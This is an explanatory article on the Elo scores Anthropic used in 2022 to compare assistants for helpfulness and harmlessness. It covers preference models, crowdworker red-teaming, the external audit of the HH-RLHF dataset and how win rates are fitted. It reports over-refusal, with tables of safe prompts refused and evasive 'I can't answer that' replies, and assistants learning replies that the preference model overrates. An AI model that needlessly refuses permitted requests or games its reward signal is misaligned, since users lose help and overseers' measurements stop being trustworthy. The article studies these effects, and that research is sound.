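# Helpfulness and Harmlessness Elo Scores in Anthropic's 2022 Preference-Training Studies

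## What the two studies trained and what they claimed

Helpfulness and harmlessness Elo scores are two ratings that researchers at the AI company Anthropic used in 2022 to compare chat assistants. The company paid online crowdworkers by the task to hold live conversations in which two models each replied at every turn, and the workers picked one of the two replies. The researchers then fitted Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players, to the wins and losses. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the comparisons.

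The helpfulness score comes from conversations in which crowdworkers asked the models for ordinary help with writing, planning or answering questions. The harmlessness score comes from conversations in which they tried to provoke harmful responses, such as abusive language or advice on robbing a bank.

Two studies report Elo scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai, Jones and colleagues trained assistants on the choices of human raters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022). In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues kept the human choices about helpfulness but had a language model make the choices about harm. The second study's best-known result is a chart that plots the two scores against each other, which Anthropic later described as a win on both.

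### Preference models and the training built on them

Both studies depend on a preference model, which is a language model retrained to output a single number for a reply. Its training data are pairs: a prompt, two replies to it, and a label marking which reply somebody chose. Training raises the score of the chosen reply above the score of the other. The gap between the scores has a definite meaning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of replies A and B, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is

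P(A > B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that A wins about 73% of the time.

Reinforcement learning then uses this number as a reward. The assistant writes a reply to a prompt, the preference model scores the reply, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In the April study Bai and colleagues ran this loop on about half a million prompts, and they subtracted a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

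r_total = r_PM − λ · D_KL(policy ‖ policy₀)

Here "policy" is the assistant in training, policy₀ is the model it started from, and D_KL measures how far the distribution of replies has moved between them. They set λ to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty might be wholly unnecessary. So the preference model's score was very nearly the whole reward. Whatever the labels happened to favour, the assistant had an incentive to produce, whether or not anyone had meant to favour it. (The case that matters most later is the evasive answer, a reply like "I can't answer that".)

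The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model supplies some or all of them.

Researchers save copies of the assistant, called snapshots, as it changes during training. Preference-model scores become less reliable as training raises them, because the assistant can learn to give replies that score well but that people don't like better. The April paper describes crowdworker comparisons between snapshots as the rigorous way to check for this, though slow and expensive.

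### The models compared

Four kinds of model carry the argument. The table describes them as the December authors built them.

| Model | Starting point | Source of helpfulness training | Source of harmlessness training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only RLHF | Pretrained language model | Human choices | None |
| HH RLHF | Pretrained language model | Human choices | Human choices |
| SL-CAI | Pretrained language model | Sample replies from helpful-only RLHF, which it imitates | Replies that helpful-only RLHF revised under written principles, which it imitates |
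| RL-CAI | SL-CAI | Human choices | A language model's choices under written principles |

"HH" stands for helpful and harmless, "SL" for supervised learning, "RL" for reinforcement learning and "CAI" for Constitutional AI, where the "constitution" is the list of principles. In the December study, Anthropic also trained a variant of RL-CAI in which the labelling model reasoned step by step before choosing between responses. This variant came out slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the plain one.

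Bai and colleagues trained RL-CAI without human labels for harm, but they still used human feedback on helpfulness. People chose the more helpful reply, and the model that wrote and revised the replies for the supervised stage had also been trained on human helpfulness feedback. RL-CAI is most naturally compared with HH RLHF, because both preference models learned about helpfulness and harmlessness, and only the source of the harm labels differs. But RL-CAI begins reinforcement learning from a model already trained on many harmless replies, while HH RLHF begins from a plain pretrained model. A gap between them on the chart could come from either difference.

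The names also refer to types of training rather than to particular models. The April assistants started from a "context-distilled" model, fine-tuned to behave as though it had been given a long prompt of sample conversations. In December the researchers skipped that step, used improved pretrained models, and trained new helpful-only and HH assistants for comparison, so the HH RLHF model on the December chart is not the one whose scores appeared in April.

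### Three papers in about a year

The method of comparison predates both studies. Askell, Bai and colleagues proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021) that an aligned assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They expected these aims to conflict, most obviously when a user asks for help with something harmful, and wrote that the best behaviour would involve a compromise.

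The paper was mainly about simpler techniques, such as giving a model a prompt full of well-behaved example conversations. To find out whether people noticed the difference, the researchers had contractors talk to two models at once and collected about 6,000 choices. They used these to fit one Elo score per model, based on how often contractors found it "more helpful and honest" than the other model. The researchers also tested for harm with a small set of written comparisons and an automated toxicity detector, but they did not calculate a harmlessness Elo, so the paper could not have shown a trade-off between two Elo scores.

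The April 2022 study used an existing procedure but scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Bai and colleagues collected separate sets of human choices for helpfulness and for harm, and deliberately let the crowdworkers decide what the two words meant. They claimed that the two scores trade off against each other, and offered evidence at two levels.

At the level of the preference models, one trained only on helpfulness choices did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness choices, and the reverse also held. A model that had learned nothing about harm would be right about half the time, so this one was systematically picking the wrong reply. The features that made a reply win in one set of conversations must often have made it lose in the other.

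The tension between helpfulness and harmlessness also appeared in the assistants themselves. Crowdworkers found the helpful-only RLHF assistants far easier to provoke into harmful replies than the HH RLHF assistants. Still, the paper described the HH assistants as very helpful and much less harmful, and reported that larger preference models handled a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data better.

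*Constitutional AI* followed on 15 December 2022, according to Anthropic's page for the paper. One of its stated motives was to reduce the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. According to the caption to the chart of scores, the two human-feedback models show a tradeoff, while the RL-CAI models learn to be "less harmful at a given level of helpfulness". Elsewhere in the paper, Bai and colleagues reported that RL-CAI was significantly more harmless than the RLHF models and SL-CAI, and that it achieved this "without a great cost" to helpfulness, a phrase that allows for some loss.

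Anthropic's later descriptions strengthened the claim. A label inside the December chart already read "Pareto Improvement", and *Constitutional AI*, an Anthropic policy memo of April 2023, explained this as meaning that Constitutional RL is "both more helpful and more harmless than standard RLHF". The same memo repeats the milder wording from the caption, as if the two were equivalent. A month later, *Claude's Constitution* (2023), Anthropic's post introducing the principles behind its assistant Claude, stated slightly more carefully that the training "can produce" such an improvement.

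### What a Pareto improvement would require

The term Pareto applies to problems with several goals and no agreed way to weigh one against another. Li, López-Ibáñez and Yao (2023), in *Multi-Objective Archiving*, give the standard definitions for the case where lower numbers are better. Higher Elo scores are better, so the inequalities are reversed here. One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on both helpfulness and harmlessness and higher on at least one.

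In an invented example, model A scores 100 for helpfulness and 50 for harmlessness, while model B scores 80 and 50. A dominates B because it is more helpful and no more harmful. Model C scores 120 and 20, so it is more helpful than A but less harmless, and neither dominates the other. The scores alone don't determine which of the two is preferable, so someone has to decide whether gaining 20 points of helpfulness justifies losing 30 points of harmlessness.

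Dominance depends only on which model has the higher score on each measure, so the arbitrary zero of an Elo scale doesn't matter here. Adding 50 points to every model's helpfulness score, for example, wouldn't change which model is ahead.

However, a training method produces a set of snapshots, so comparing methods requires a definition of dominance between sets. Li and colleagues define set X as dominating set Y if every member of Y is dominated by some member of X. Suppose one method yields snapshots with (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores of (60, 90) and (100, 70), and a second yields (50, 60), (90, 40) and (120, 10). The first method's snapshots dominate the second's first two. But none of them reaches a helpfulness of 120, so the second method's third snapshot, though much less harmless, is enough to prevent the first method from dominating the second.

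They also define a weaker relation, "better", which permits ties. X is better than Y if every member of Y has a member of X at least as good on both scores, and some member of X has no such match in Y. Because of the leftover snapshot, this relation doesn't hold either. Li, Chen and Yao (2020), in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*, caution that even this relation leaves many pairs of sets incomparable. They add that when there are two goals, plotting the points allows an intuitive comparison but gives no quantitative result.

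Under these definitions, the two versions of Anthropic's claim are not equivalent. "Less harmful at a given level of helpfulness" applies only to levels of helpfulness that both methods reached. At each such level, the RL-CAI snapshot ties on helpfulness and wins on harmlessness, so it dominates its RLHF counterpart. If the most helpful RLHF snapshot were more helpful than every RL-CAI snapshot, the caption would still be true, but the RL-CAI set would not dominate the RLHF set.

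The claim "Both more helpful and more harmless than standard RLHF" compares two methods as though each were a single model. It could be true of one chosen snapshot from each run but false of the runs as a whole. It also depends on what counts as standard RLHF, since the chart includes both a helpful-only model and an HH one. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", the December paper, describes the chart more modestly as a "rough outline of a pareto frontier for each model", meaning the outer edge of the score pairs a method reached. Whether the points support a stronger claim is disputed.

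### Which paper the chart comes from

People easily credit the chart of helpfulness against harmlessness to the April paper, because that paper described the tension between the two, but the chart is from the December paper. The April paper opens with a figure that reports helpfulness Elo and harmlessness Elo separately for assistants of different sizes. Readers can see the tension there by comparing the two scores.

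Two other April figures are less similar to the December chart than they look. One tracks both helpfulness and harmlessness through the training of a single assistant with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but it plots preference-model scores on prompts held back from training, and crowdworkers did not judge those replies. The other tracks Elo scores from crowdworkers through training, but only for helpfulness.

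The chart of harmlessness Elo against helpfulness Elo across training is from the December 2022 paper. Its points are snapshots from the 52-billion-parameter reinforcement-learning runs, with later snapshots further to the right. Bai and colleagues also showed the two scores separately in that paper, once by model size and once by amount of training, which probably adds to the confusion.

Crowdworkers in the December study were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, a rule the April study did not have. The December paper gives this as the probable reason that its harmlessness gap between helpful-only and HH RLHF is much smaller than April's. A harmlessness score from the April paper therefore does not belong on the December chart, even if the model has the same name.

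## How the crowdworker comparisons were collected

Most of the choices crowdworkers made in Anthropic's April study became training data for preference models. Others came from comparison tests, whose wins and losses were used to calculate the Elo scores. Crowdworkers made both kinds of choice in the same sort of chat, so the design of the task affected both what the assistants learned and how people graded them.

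### One turn of the conversation

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers hold open-ended chats in which they chose between two replies, and the chat continued from the reply they picked. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In the training data, the two replies could come from different models or from the same model.

The researchers expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to turn into rules. They also favored dialogue because almost any text task can be done as a conversation. But each worker judges a different conversation, which makes it hard to check one worker's judgement against another's. The worker's choice of reply also determines how the conversation continues, so the data don't include what would have followed the rejected reply.

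Workers compared two replies using a row of buttons that ran from a strong preference for reply A to a strong preference for reply B. Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison with the weakest level of preference and counted each of the rest as a win of equal weight, regardless of strength. There is a case for dropping nearly random choices because they add noise, and ignoring strength avoids the question of whether one worker's "strong" equals another's. But the preference model is then trained on few close calls, and a win on style counts as much as a win because the other reply was dangerous.

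Late in the project, the researchers let workers hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, edit one of the replies. They assumed each edit was an improvement, so they recorded the edited version as better than the original. These pairs made up less than 10% of the data from that phase.

### The helpfulness instructions

Bai and colleagues left the meaning of "helpful" largely to the workers, but gave them basic instructions in a pop-up and an optional longer page of worked examples. On that page, the researchers asked workers to pick the "more helpful and honest" reply and compared good help to the help of a friend or an expert. They warned workers against rewarding invented statistics, made-up web addresses, or claims to have looked something up.

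The researchers also asked workers to press one of the middle buttons when two replies were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences, so workers who followed this advice kept many pairs of bad replies out of the helpfulness data.

In one worked example related to the problem of evasive answers, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. The researchers criticized a reply that gave a made-up exact price, and praised one that gave a rough estimate while disclosing the lack of live information. They rated a third reply, which explained only that the assistant couldn't search the internet and so couldn't help, as good but less helpful than the estimate.

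Anthropic's researchers also told helpfulness workers that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. Training on the helpfulness data may therefore teach a model to refuse some requests, even though they collected the harmlessness data separately.

Despite the warnings about links, workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work, though they could have checked them with a single click. The researchers hadn't expected workers to do much fact-checking. The helpfulness data therefore measure how helpful a reply seemed to someone reading it in the chat, which can differ from how sound its advice was.

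### Why red-teamers picked the worse reply

Workers collecting harmlessness data did red-teaming instead, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. Their pop-up was titled "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". At each turn of the conversation, they picked the more harmful of two replies.

Workers' choices in red-teaming conversations have to be reversed for training, so that the reply the worker rejected counts as the better one. Suppose a worker asks how to break into a car, and one reply describes a tool for the job while the other says it doesn't understand the question. The worker picks the first, and the preference model learns to score the second higher. The second reply only had to be less harmful than the first. The worker's next message then builds on the harmful reply, so red-teaming conversations tended to get worse as they went on, while helpfulness conversations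 tended to get better.

Bai and colleagues asked workers to pick the more harmful reply so that workers could fully trick and exploit the models, which suited other research on harmfulness at the company. This also gave workers a single aim. In early trials, workers had to provoke harmful behaviour but pick the least harmful reply, which confused some of them and often led to errors in the data.

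Under this rule, the comparisons teach a model mostly what to avoid and little about how to handle a harmful request well. The researchers came to believe the rule had made it harder to train assistants that were both helpful and harmless. They advised others to have workers mainly choose replies that move a conversation in a better direction, and planned to do this themselves with clearer instructions.

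### Who the workers were and how often they agreed

Most workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Anthropic invited workers based in the United States who held the site's "Masters" qualification. The researchers had also tried MTurk's general and international workers, but judged their work to be of considerably lower quality, based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study.

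Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the early data. The researchers reviewed these workers and kept a list of "select" ones, judging them mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and raised interesting topics would also be better judges of replies. They added freelancers from Upwork after similarly light vetting, and eventually had around 30 select workers, about half of them from Upwork.

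The researchers paid MTurk workers by the task and Upwork workers by the hour. Hourly pay made it easier to encourage careful conversations, but MTurk workers were faster and supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers tried to keep everyone's pay well above California's minimum wage. They also talked to the select workers every day on Slack, where they discussed difficult cases.

A second, less closely managed group of MTurk workers mainly did red-teaming, on an irregular schedule. That probably means the harmlessness data relied more on people whom Anthropic had vetted less. (The researchers warned red-teamers about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to helpfulness tasks.)

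Selecting workers by their writing took little effort and favoured interesting conversations, but it didn't show that they made good choices. Researchers more commonly check workers against a set of correct answers, but Bai and colleagues said this suited their task poorly. When they had workers review each other's conversations, those who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, because better conversations led to harder choices. The difficulty of the choices also changed as the models changed. The researchers then considered judging workers by how well they reviewed other people's conversations, but the results matched poorly with their own spot-checks.

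Bai and colleagues afterwards measured how often crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic researchers. On about 320 comparisons, the two groups picked the same reply around 63% of the time, which the paper called poor compared with similar projects. Guessing would give 50%, so this is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With so few comparisons, the sampling error is about five percentage points in either direction. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their preference model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

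The workers may have disagreed with the researchers without being careless. Sensible people can differ about which of two similar replies is more helpful, and the researchers had chosen not to define helpfulness. Still, a preference model trained on these choices learns what a small group of workers preferred, and Anthropic's staff often preferred something else. The largest preference model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the workers' choices did, possibly because training averaged out some of the workers' individual quirks.

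### How much data they collected

Bai and colleagues divided the April data into three batches according to the models that wrote the replies.

| Batch | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The context-distilled starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, with a preference model selecting from several candidate replies (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
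| Online | RLHF assistants, replaced about once a week for around five weeks | 22,000 | None |

The later batches helped train the preference models to tell good replies from very good ones. The researchers deployed several snapshots to workers at once, partly to keep the replies varied. But almost all of this work was on helpfulness. About 95% of the red-teaming comparisons come from the base batch, so almost all the harmlessness data compare replies from the weakest assistant in the project.

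The pool of workers also changed during the project. Bai and colleagues thought its quality had probably improved, but noted that experienced workers may have drifted towards more esoteric conversations because the researchers discouraged repetition. Differences between early and late batches can therefore reflect changes in the workers as well as in the models.

### What an audit found in the released data

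Anthropic released the comparisons publicly as a dataset called HH-RLHF. Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues (2024) reported in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* that other developers had trained more than 200 models on it. They believed their study was the first outside audit of any preference dataset.

They mainly wanted to know what the winning replies in the harmlessness data looked like. They read 400 conversations to develop a set of categories, then labelled a random 10% (about 4,200) of the roughly 42,000 conversations. They judged each winning reply on its own merits, regardless of whether it was better than the losing reply.

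In 11.8% of the conversations, the assistant's behavior was acceptable, meaning that it declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model wrote nonsense, repeated the question or didn't understand it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful. In one of these, a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. The winning reply asks whether he has other homeless friends to choose from, and the losing one suggests accusing the man of a second killing.

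Chehbouni and colleagues called this an "illusion of choice", since neither option was harmless. The red-teaming rule makes the finding less surprising, because workers picked the worse reply and the other counted as preferred even if nobody thought it was good. The starting model's weakness probably contributed too. But the rule can't be the whole explanation. In BeaverTails, a later dataset built from Anthropic's red-teaming data, annotators judged whether each reply was safe before ranking pairs, and the audit reports that 45% of the preferred replies were still harmful.

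When both replies in a pair are harmful but ranked correctly, the pair still gives a preference model correct information about which is worse, but no example of a good reply. The 44.5% isn't a count of evasive answers, because the audit would count a flat refusal on safety grounds as acceptable and a claim not to understand as unhelpful.

Each label reflects one auditor's judgement. When the auditors relabelled 400 conversations, the overall proportions barely changed, but agreement on individual conversations was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Individual labels are therefore uncertain, but the finding that most winning replies were either failures or harmful looks fairly secure.

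The audit also shows that when Anthropic left "harm" undefined, workers covered topics from racism and drugs to theft and privacy, as the researchers had wanted. But the severity also varied, with some workers asking about violent crime and others asking what the assistant would write in alphabet soup. The dataset has no labels for severity, so a choice between two replies about soup counts as much as a choice between two about violence.

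To see what models learn from this data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models that had not previously had extensive safety training. They compared the effects of training on the helpfulness portion and on the full dataset by testing the models on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts contain words or phrases that might trigger a needless refusal.

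| Model | Safe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Safe prompts refused, full data | Unsafe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Unsafe prompts refused, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 1.0% | 62.5% |

Adding the harmlessness data made every model refuse many more unsafe prompts, but also many safe ones. The auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they counted some confused replies as refusals. They noticed that the models had become more likely to apologise for not understanding, much like the failed replies that were preferred in the training data.

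These results don't transfer directly to Anthropic's assistants, which were far larger and trained differently. Chehbouni and colleagues first taught their models to imitate the winning replies, then trained them directly on the pairs, without a separate preference model. Imitation copies a failed or harmful reply even if it won only by default. Anthropic's April assistants instead learned from the comparisons through a preference model's scores.

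The auditors also found uneven treatment of demographic groups. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness prompts, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpfulness prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, compared with 20% of those containing the word "older".

About 4% of the comparisons had prompts containing one of 50 identity terms. Removing them lowered GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts from 34% to 23%, but its refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 61% to 49%, so part of the change was a general drop in refusing. Pythia's refusals of safe prompts didn't fall.

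Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness could partly come from oversimplified goals or poor data. Half of the 100 influential papers they surveyed treated it as a consequence of making models safe. Their findings make their explanation plausible, but they didn't collect better comparisons and train on them, so the audit doesn't show how much of the trade-off would remain.

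### How a comparison test worked

In a comparison test, workers chose between two replies at every turn, one from each of the models being compared. Bai and colleagues used these choices to calculate a win rate for each pair of models.

Live conversation lets workers ask follow-up questions and try things that a fixed list of prompts would miss. But both models continue the same conversation, so if the worker picks model A's first reply, model B's second reply depends partly on what A wrote. The choices within a conversation also share a worker and a topic, so four choices from one conversation provide less information than four from separate conversations.

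The researchers added crowdworkers' choices from comparison tests to the preference models' training data, including some from tests that compared models of different sizes. Near the end of the project, they often put several RLHF assistants into the ordinary chat at once to collect training data and compare the models at the same time.

The April assistants therefore learned from a pool of workers who also supplied their grades. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether training gave those workers more of what they liked. It is weaker evidence that other people would prefer the same assistants, particularly when a few dozen workers did so much of the choosing. (The December study used workers from a different supplier for its tests.)

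Technical settings can also affect the results. Anthropic used top-p sampling, which stops a model from choosing very unlikely words, in the December 2021 tests. In April the researchers turned it off for all the models after finding that the RLHF assistants gave better-liked replies without it. The context-distilled models' Elo scores were then closer together than those of comparable models in 2021. Bai and colleagues thought the setting was the main reason, but also suggested that the pool of workers had changed, or that the workers' expectations had risen after weeks of talking to better assistants.

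## How win rates become Elo scores

A comparison test between two models produces a tally, such as 64 choices for model A and 36 for model B. Because Anthropic's researchers compared many models and snapshots, they used Elo scores to summarise all the tallies with one number per model. The scores are easier to read than a grid of win rates, but calculating them requires assuming that win rates between different pairs of models follow a consistent pattern, and people's actual choices don't always fit that pattern.

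### The formula

If one model has an Elo lead of d points over another, its predicted chance of winning a comparison is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 0 gives 50%, a lead of 100 gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. Turning the formula around converts an observed win rate p into a lead:

d = 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

Near an even split, each extra percentage point of wins adds about 7 Elo points. It adds more at the extremes. Going from 90% to 91%, for example, adds about 20.

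The April paper by Bai and colleagues omits the minus sign from the formula, so a model with a 100-point lead gets a win rate of 36%. The printed version is correct only if the difference means the opponent's score minus the model's own. The error probably didn't affect the results, because the paper's equation for fitting the scores has the correct signs.

The formula is a form of the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Their model gives each competitor a positive strength s and sets

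P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Writing the strength as 10^(E/400), where E is the Elo score, produces the Elo formula. Writing it as e^r, where r is a preference-model score, produces the formula for preference models given earlier. The two scales therefore differ only in their units:

E = (400 / ln 10) · r ≈ 174 · r

A lead of one preference-model point equals a lead of 174 Elo. Bai and colleagues treated the two units as interchangeable in principle, but to avoid confusion they used Elo for people's choices and preference-model points for a preference model's scores.

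An Elo lead measures how often workers prefer one model's replies, not how much better those replies are. If model A wins 90% of comparisons with model B because it is always slightly more polite, A leads by about 380 Elo. Suppose instead that the two are equally good on nine requests out of ten, but B explains how to build a bomb on the tenth. If workers split evenly on the nine and always choose A on the tenth, A wins 55% of the time and leads by only about 35 Elo.

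### Fitting more than two models

If model A wins 64% of its comparisons with model B, it leads B by 100 Elo points. If B wins 57% of its comparisons with model C, it leads C by 50 points. Elo leads add up, so A should lead C by 150 points and win about 70% of their comparisons.

But suppose workers also compare A with C, and A wins only 60%. On its own, that result implies a lead of 70 Elo, and no three scores can match all three win rates. Bai and colleagues handled such conflicts by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For a pair of models with N_A and N_B wins, the quantity to maximise is

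−N_A · ln(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)) − N_B · ln(1 + e^(r_A − r_B))

where r is the Elo score divided by 174. With several pairs, the researcher adds up one such expression for each. If workers made the same number of comparisons for all three pairs in the example, the best fit is as follows.

| Pair | Observed win rate | Elo lead from that pair alone | Fitted Elo lead | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
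| A against B | 64% | 100 | 73 | 60% |
| B against C | 57% | 50 | 24 | 53% |
| A against C | 60% | 70 | 97 | 64% |

The fitted scores miss each observed win rate by between three and four percentage points, but they reproduce each model's total number of wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, A won 64 + 60 = 124, and the fitted scores also predict 124. If workers had compared one pair much more often than the others, the fit would have matched that pair more closely and the others less closely.

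Fitted scores don't show whether the underlying win rates were consistent. If nobody had compared A with C, the fit would have put A 150 points ahead, and no data would have contradicted it.

Leaving out ties also spreads the models' scores further apart than counting each tie as half a win for each side. Bai and colleagues left unsure choices out of the comparison tests, as they did with the training data. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, counts ties as half wins, as does *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026). If A wins 40 of 100 comparisons, B wins 20 and 40 are ties, leaving out the ties gives A two thirds of the wins and a lead of 120 Elo, while splitting them gives A 60% and a lead of 70.

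### Ratings that depend on the order of games

Chess players' ratings usually change after each game, which is a different procedure from Anthropic's. The update is

new rating = old rating + K · (result − predicted chance of winning)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far a single game can move the rating. Suppose two models start level, K is 32, and each wins one game. The winner of the second game finishes about 3 points ahead, because it beat an opponent whose rating had just gone up.

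In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much the order of games affects Elo ratings for language models. They simulated 1,000 games between two models and reshuffled the order up to 10,000 times. The ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of the games. When the win rate was close to 50%, ratings from a single ordering were unreliable, but averaging over 100 or more orderings made them stable. Human choices on 400 prompts showed much the same pattern. Ratings were stable for two models that split the wins 64 to 36, but not for two that split them 51 to 49.

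Some of this instability would remain with any method. A model with a true win rate of 51% will still lose more than half of 1,000 games about a quarter of the time, and reshuffling can't correct that.

Boubdir and colleagues cite both Anthropic studies as examples of Elo in use, but the order of comparisons doesn't affect those studies' scores, because maximum likelihood uses only the total wins for each pair. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing models on questions about scientific literature, fits all its comparisons at once so that its scores don't depend on order.

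The other warning from Boubdir and colleagues does apply. Elo assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin. They found that this assumption often fails for closely matched models, and advised caution whenever the data don't cover every pair.

### The human writers

Some results in the April study don't fit on one Elo scale. Besides their crowdworkers, Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to write near-ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. The researchers removed the final reply from each conversation and had two assistants, HH RLHF and helpful-only RLHF, each write 17 replacements. From each set of 17, they kept the reply that a preference model ranked in the middle. Crowdworkers then ranked the two kept replies against the writer's.

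The workers preferred HH RLHF to the writers 56% of the time, which implies a lead of 42 Elo. They preferred helpful-only RLHF to the writers 51% of the time, which implies a lead of 7. By these comparisons, HH RLHF was 35 points more helpful than helpful-only RLHF. But when workers chatted with the assistants and judged them on helpfulness, they preferred helpful-only RLHF.

Bai and colleagues presumed this was because the writers' prompts differed from crowdworkers' usual conversations. They left the ranking of the two assistants unchanged and showed the writers on their chart as a wide horizontal band instead of a line.

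If their explanation is right, an Elo score reflects how a model performs on a particular mix of requests, and a different mix could reverse the order. The researchers described many of the writers' prompts as "softball questions" that models easily do well on, so a more demanding set might have favoured the writers. The format may also have mattered, since the workers judged a single reply and couldn't ask follow-up questions. Chance could also have contributed. If the two win rates came from separate samples, each sample would need about 800 comparisons for a gap of five percentage points to reach two standard errors.

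### Why people's scores rose less than predicted

Preference-model points convert to Elo, so a preference model can predict how much crowdworkers will like an assistant. Bai and colleagues tested such predictions in April by having workers compare snapshots from the training of their final assistants. The helpfulness Elo based on workers' choices rose substantially during training, but clearly less than the preference model had predicted.

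The researchers suggested three reasons why the predictions differed from the test results. First, the predictions came from single replies to conversations that other models had written, while in the tests the two competing models wrote the assistant's side throughout. Second, score differences may not add up across models. If A is 2 points ahead of B and B is 2 points ahead of C, the formula puts A 4 points ahead of C and predicts that A wins 98% of the time, but the researchers expected the true lead to be smaller. Third, training might have taught the assistant to write replies that the preference model overrates.

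To separate these causes, they calculated Elo in four ways:

1. They took the preference model's average score on prompts held back from training, and converted it to Elo.
2. They took its average score on the conversations from the workers' tests.
3. They had the preference model choose between the two replies at each turn of those conversations, and fitted Elo scores to its choices.
4. They fitted Elo scores to the workers' own choices.

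Using the workers' conversations instead of the held-out prompts closed a large part of the gap. Fitting the preference model's choices instead of averaging its scores made little difference. The rest of the gap came from disagreement between the preference model and the workers about the same pairs of replies.

The preference models were well calibrated on ordinary held-out comparisons, especially those trained only on helpfulness data. Replies given an 80% chance of winning won about 80% of the time. The models were less well calibrated on replies from an assistant trained to score highly. This may be partly because the choices were harder. The final preference model picked the workers' preferred reply 74% of the time in the earliest batch of data but only 67% of the time in the batch from RLHF assistants.

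The preference model usually scored the assistants' replies above the writers', but Bai and colleagues thought the margin might be largely due to the assistants overfitting to that model. So multiplying a preference-model score by 174 converts it to Elo units, but we can't infer from the result how people would actually choose.

### Where zero is

Because only the differences between Elo scores carry meaning, researchers have to fix the scale somewhere, usually by giving one model a chosen score.

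| Source | Fixed point |
|---|---|
| April 2022 study | The 52-billion-parameter context-distilled model at 0 |
| December 2022 study, scores during training | SL-CAI at 0 |
| Anthropic's follow-up study, 2023 | A partly trained helpful-only RLHF model with 175 billion parameters at 0 |
| Chatbot Arena | One version of the open model Mixtral at 1,114 |

A harmlessness score of 100 means a 100-point lead over the context-distilled model in the April study and over SL-CAI in the December study. In the December study, the RLHF runs start below zero on both measures because they begin from a pretrained model that workers found less helpful and less harmless than SL-CAI. The follow-up is *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), and the Chatbot Arena figure comes from *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

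The helpfulness and harmlessness scales also have separate zero points. A model that scores 80 for helpfulness and 40 for harmlessness has a bigger lead over the reference model in helpfulness than in harmlessness, but this doesn't mean it is more helpful than harmless.

The April and December studies did not test a common model under the same conditions, because the models, the workers and the instructions about evasive answers had all changed. If they had, a reader could align the two sets of scores by shifting one set until that model's scores matched.

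Different workers can also change the spacing between scores, which no shift can repair. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) points out that raters may rush, guess or lose focus, and that some are more reliable than others. Suppose careful workers prefer A to B 70% of the time, a lead of 147 Elo. If a fifth of all choices become coin flips, A's win rate falls to 66% and its lead to 115, although neither model has changed. The paper proposes estimating each rater's reliability together with the scores. (Two of its researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of rating service.)

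### How precise the December scores are

In December, Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons to score 24 snapshots. They left the error bars off the chart of harmlessness against helpfulness to keep it readable, but readers can roughly estimate their size from these totals.

The 10,274 helpfulness comparisons each involved two of the 24 snapshots, so the average snapshot took part in about 856 of them (2 × 10,274 / 24). The standard error of a win rate near 50% from n independent choices is √(0.25/n). For 856 choices, that is 1.7 percentage points, or about 12 Elo at 7 Elo per percentage point.

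| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per snapshot | 856 | 678 |
| Standard error of the win rate | 1.7 points | 1.9 points |
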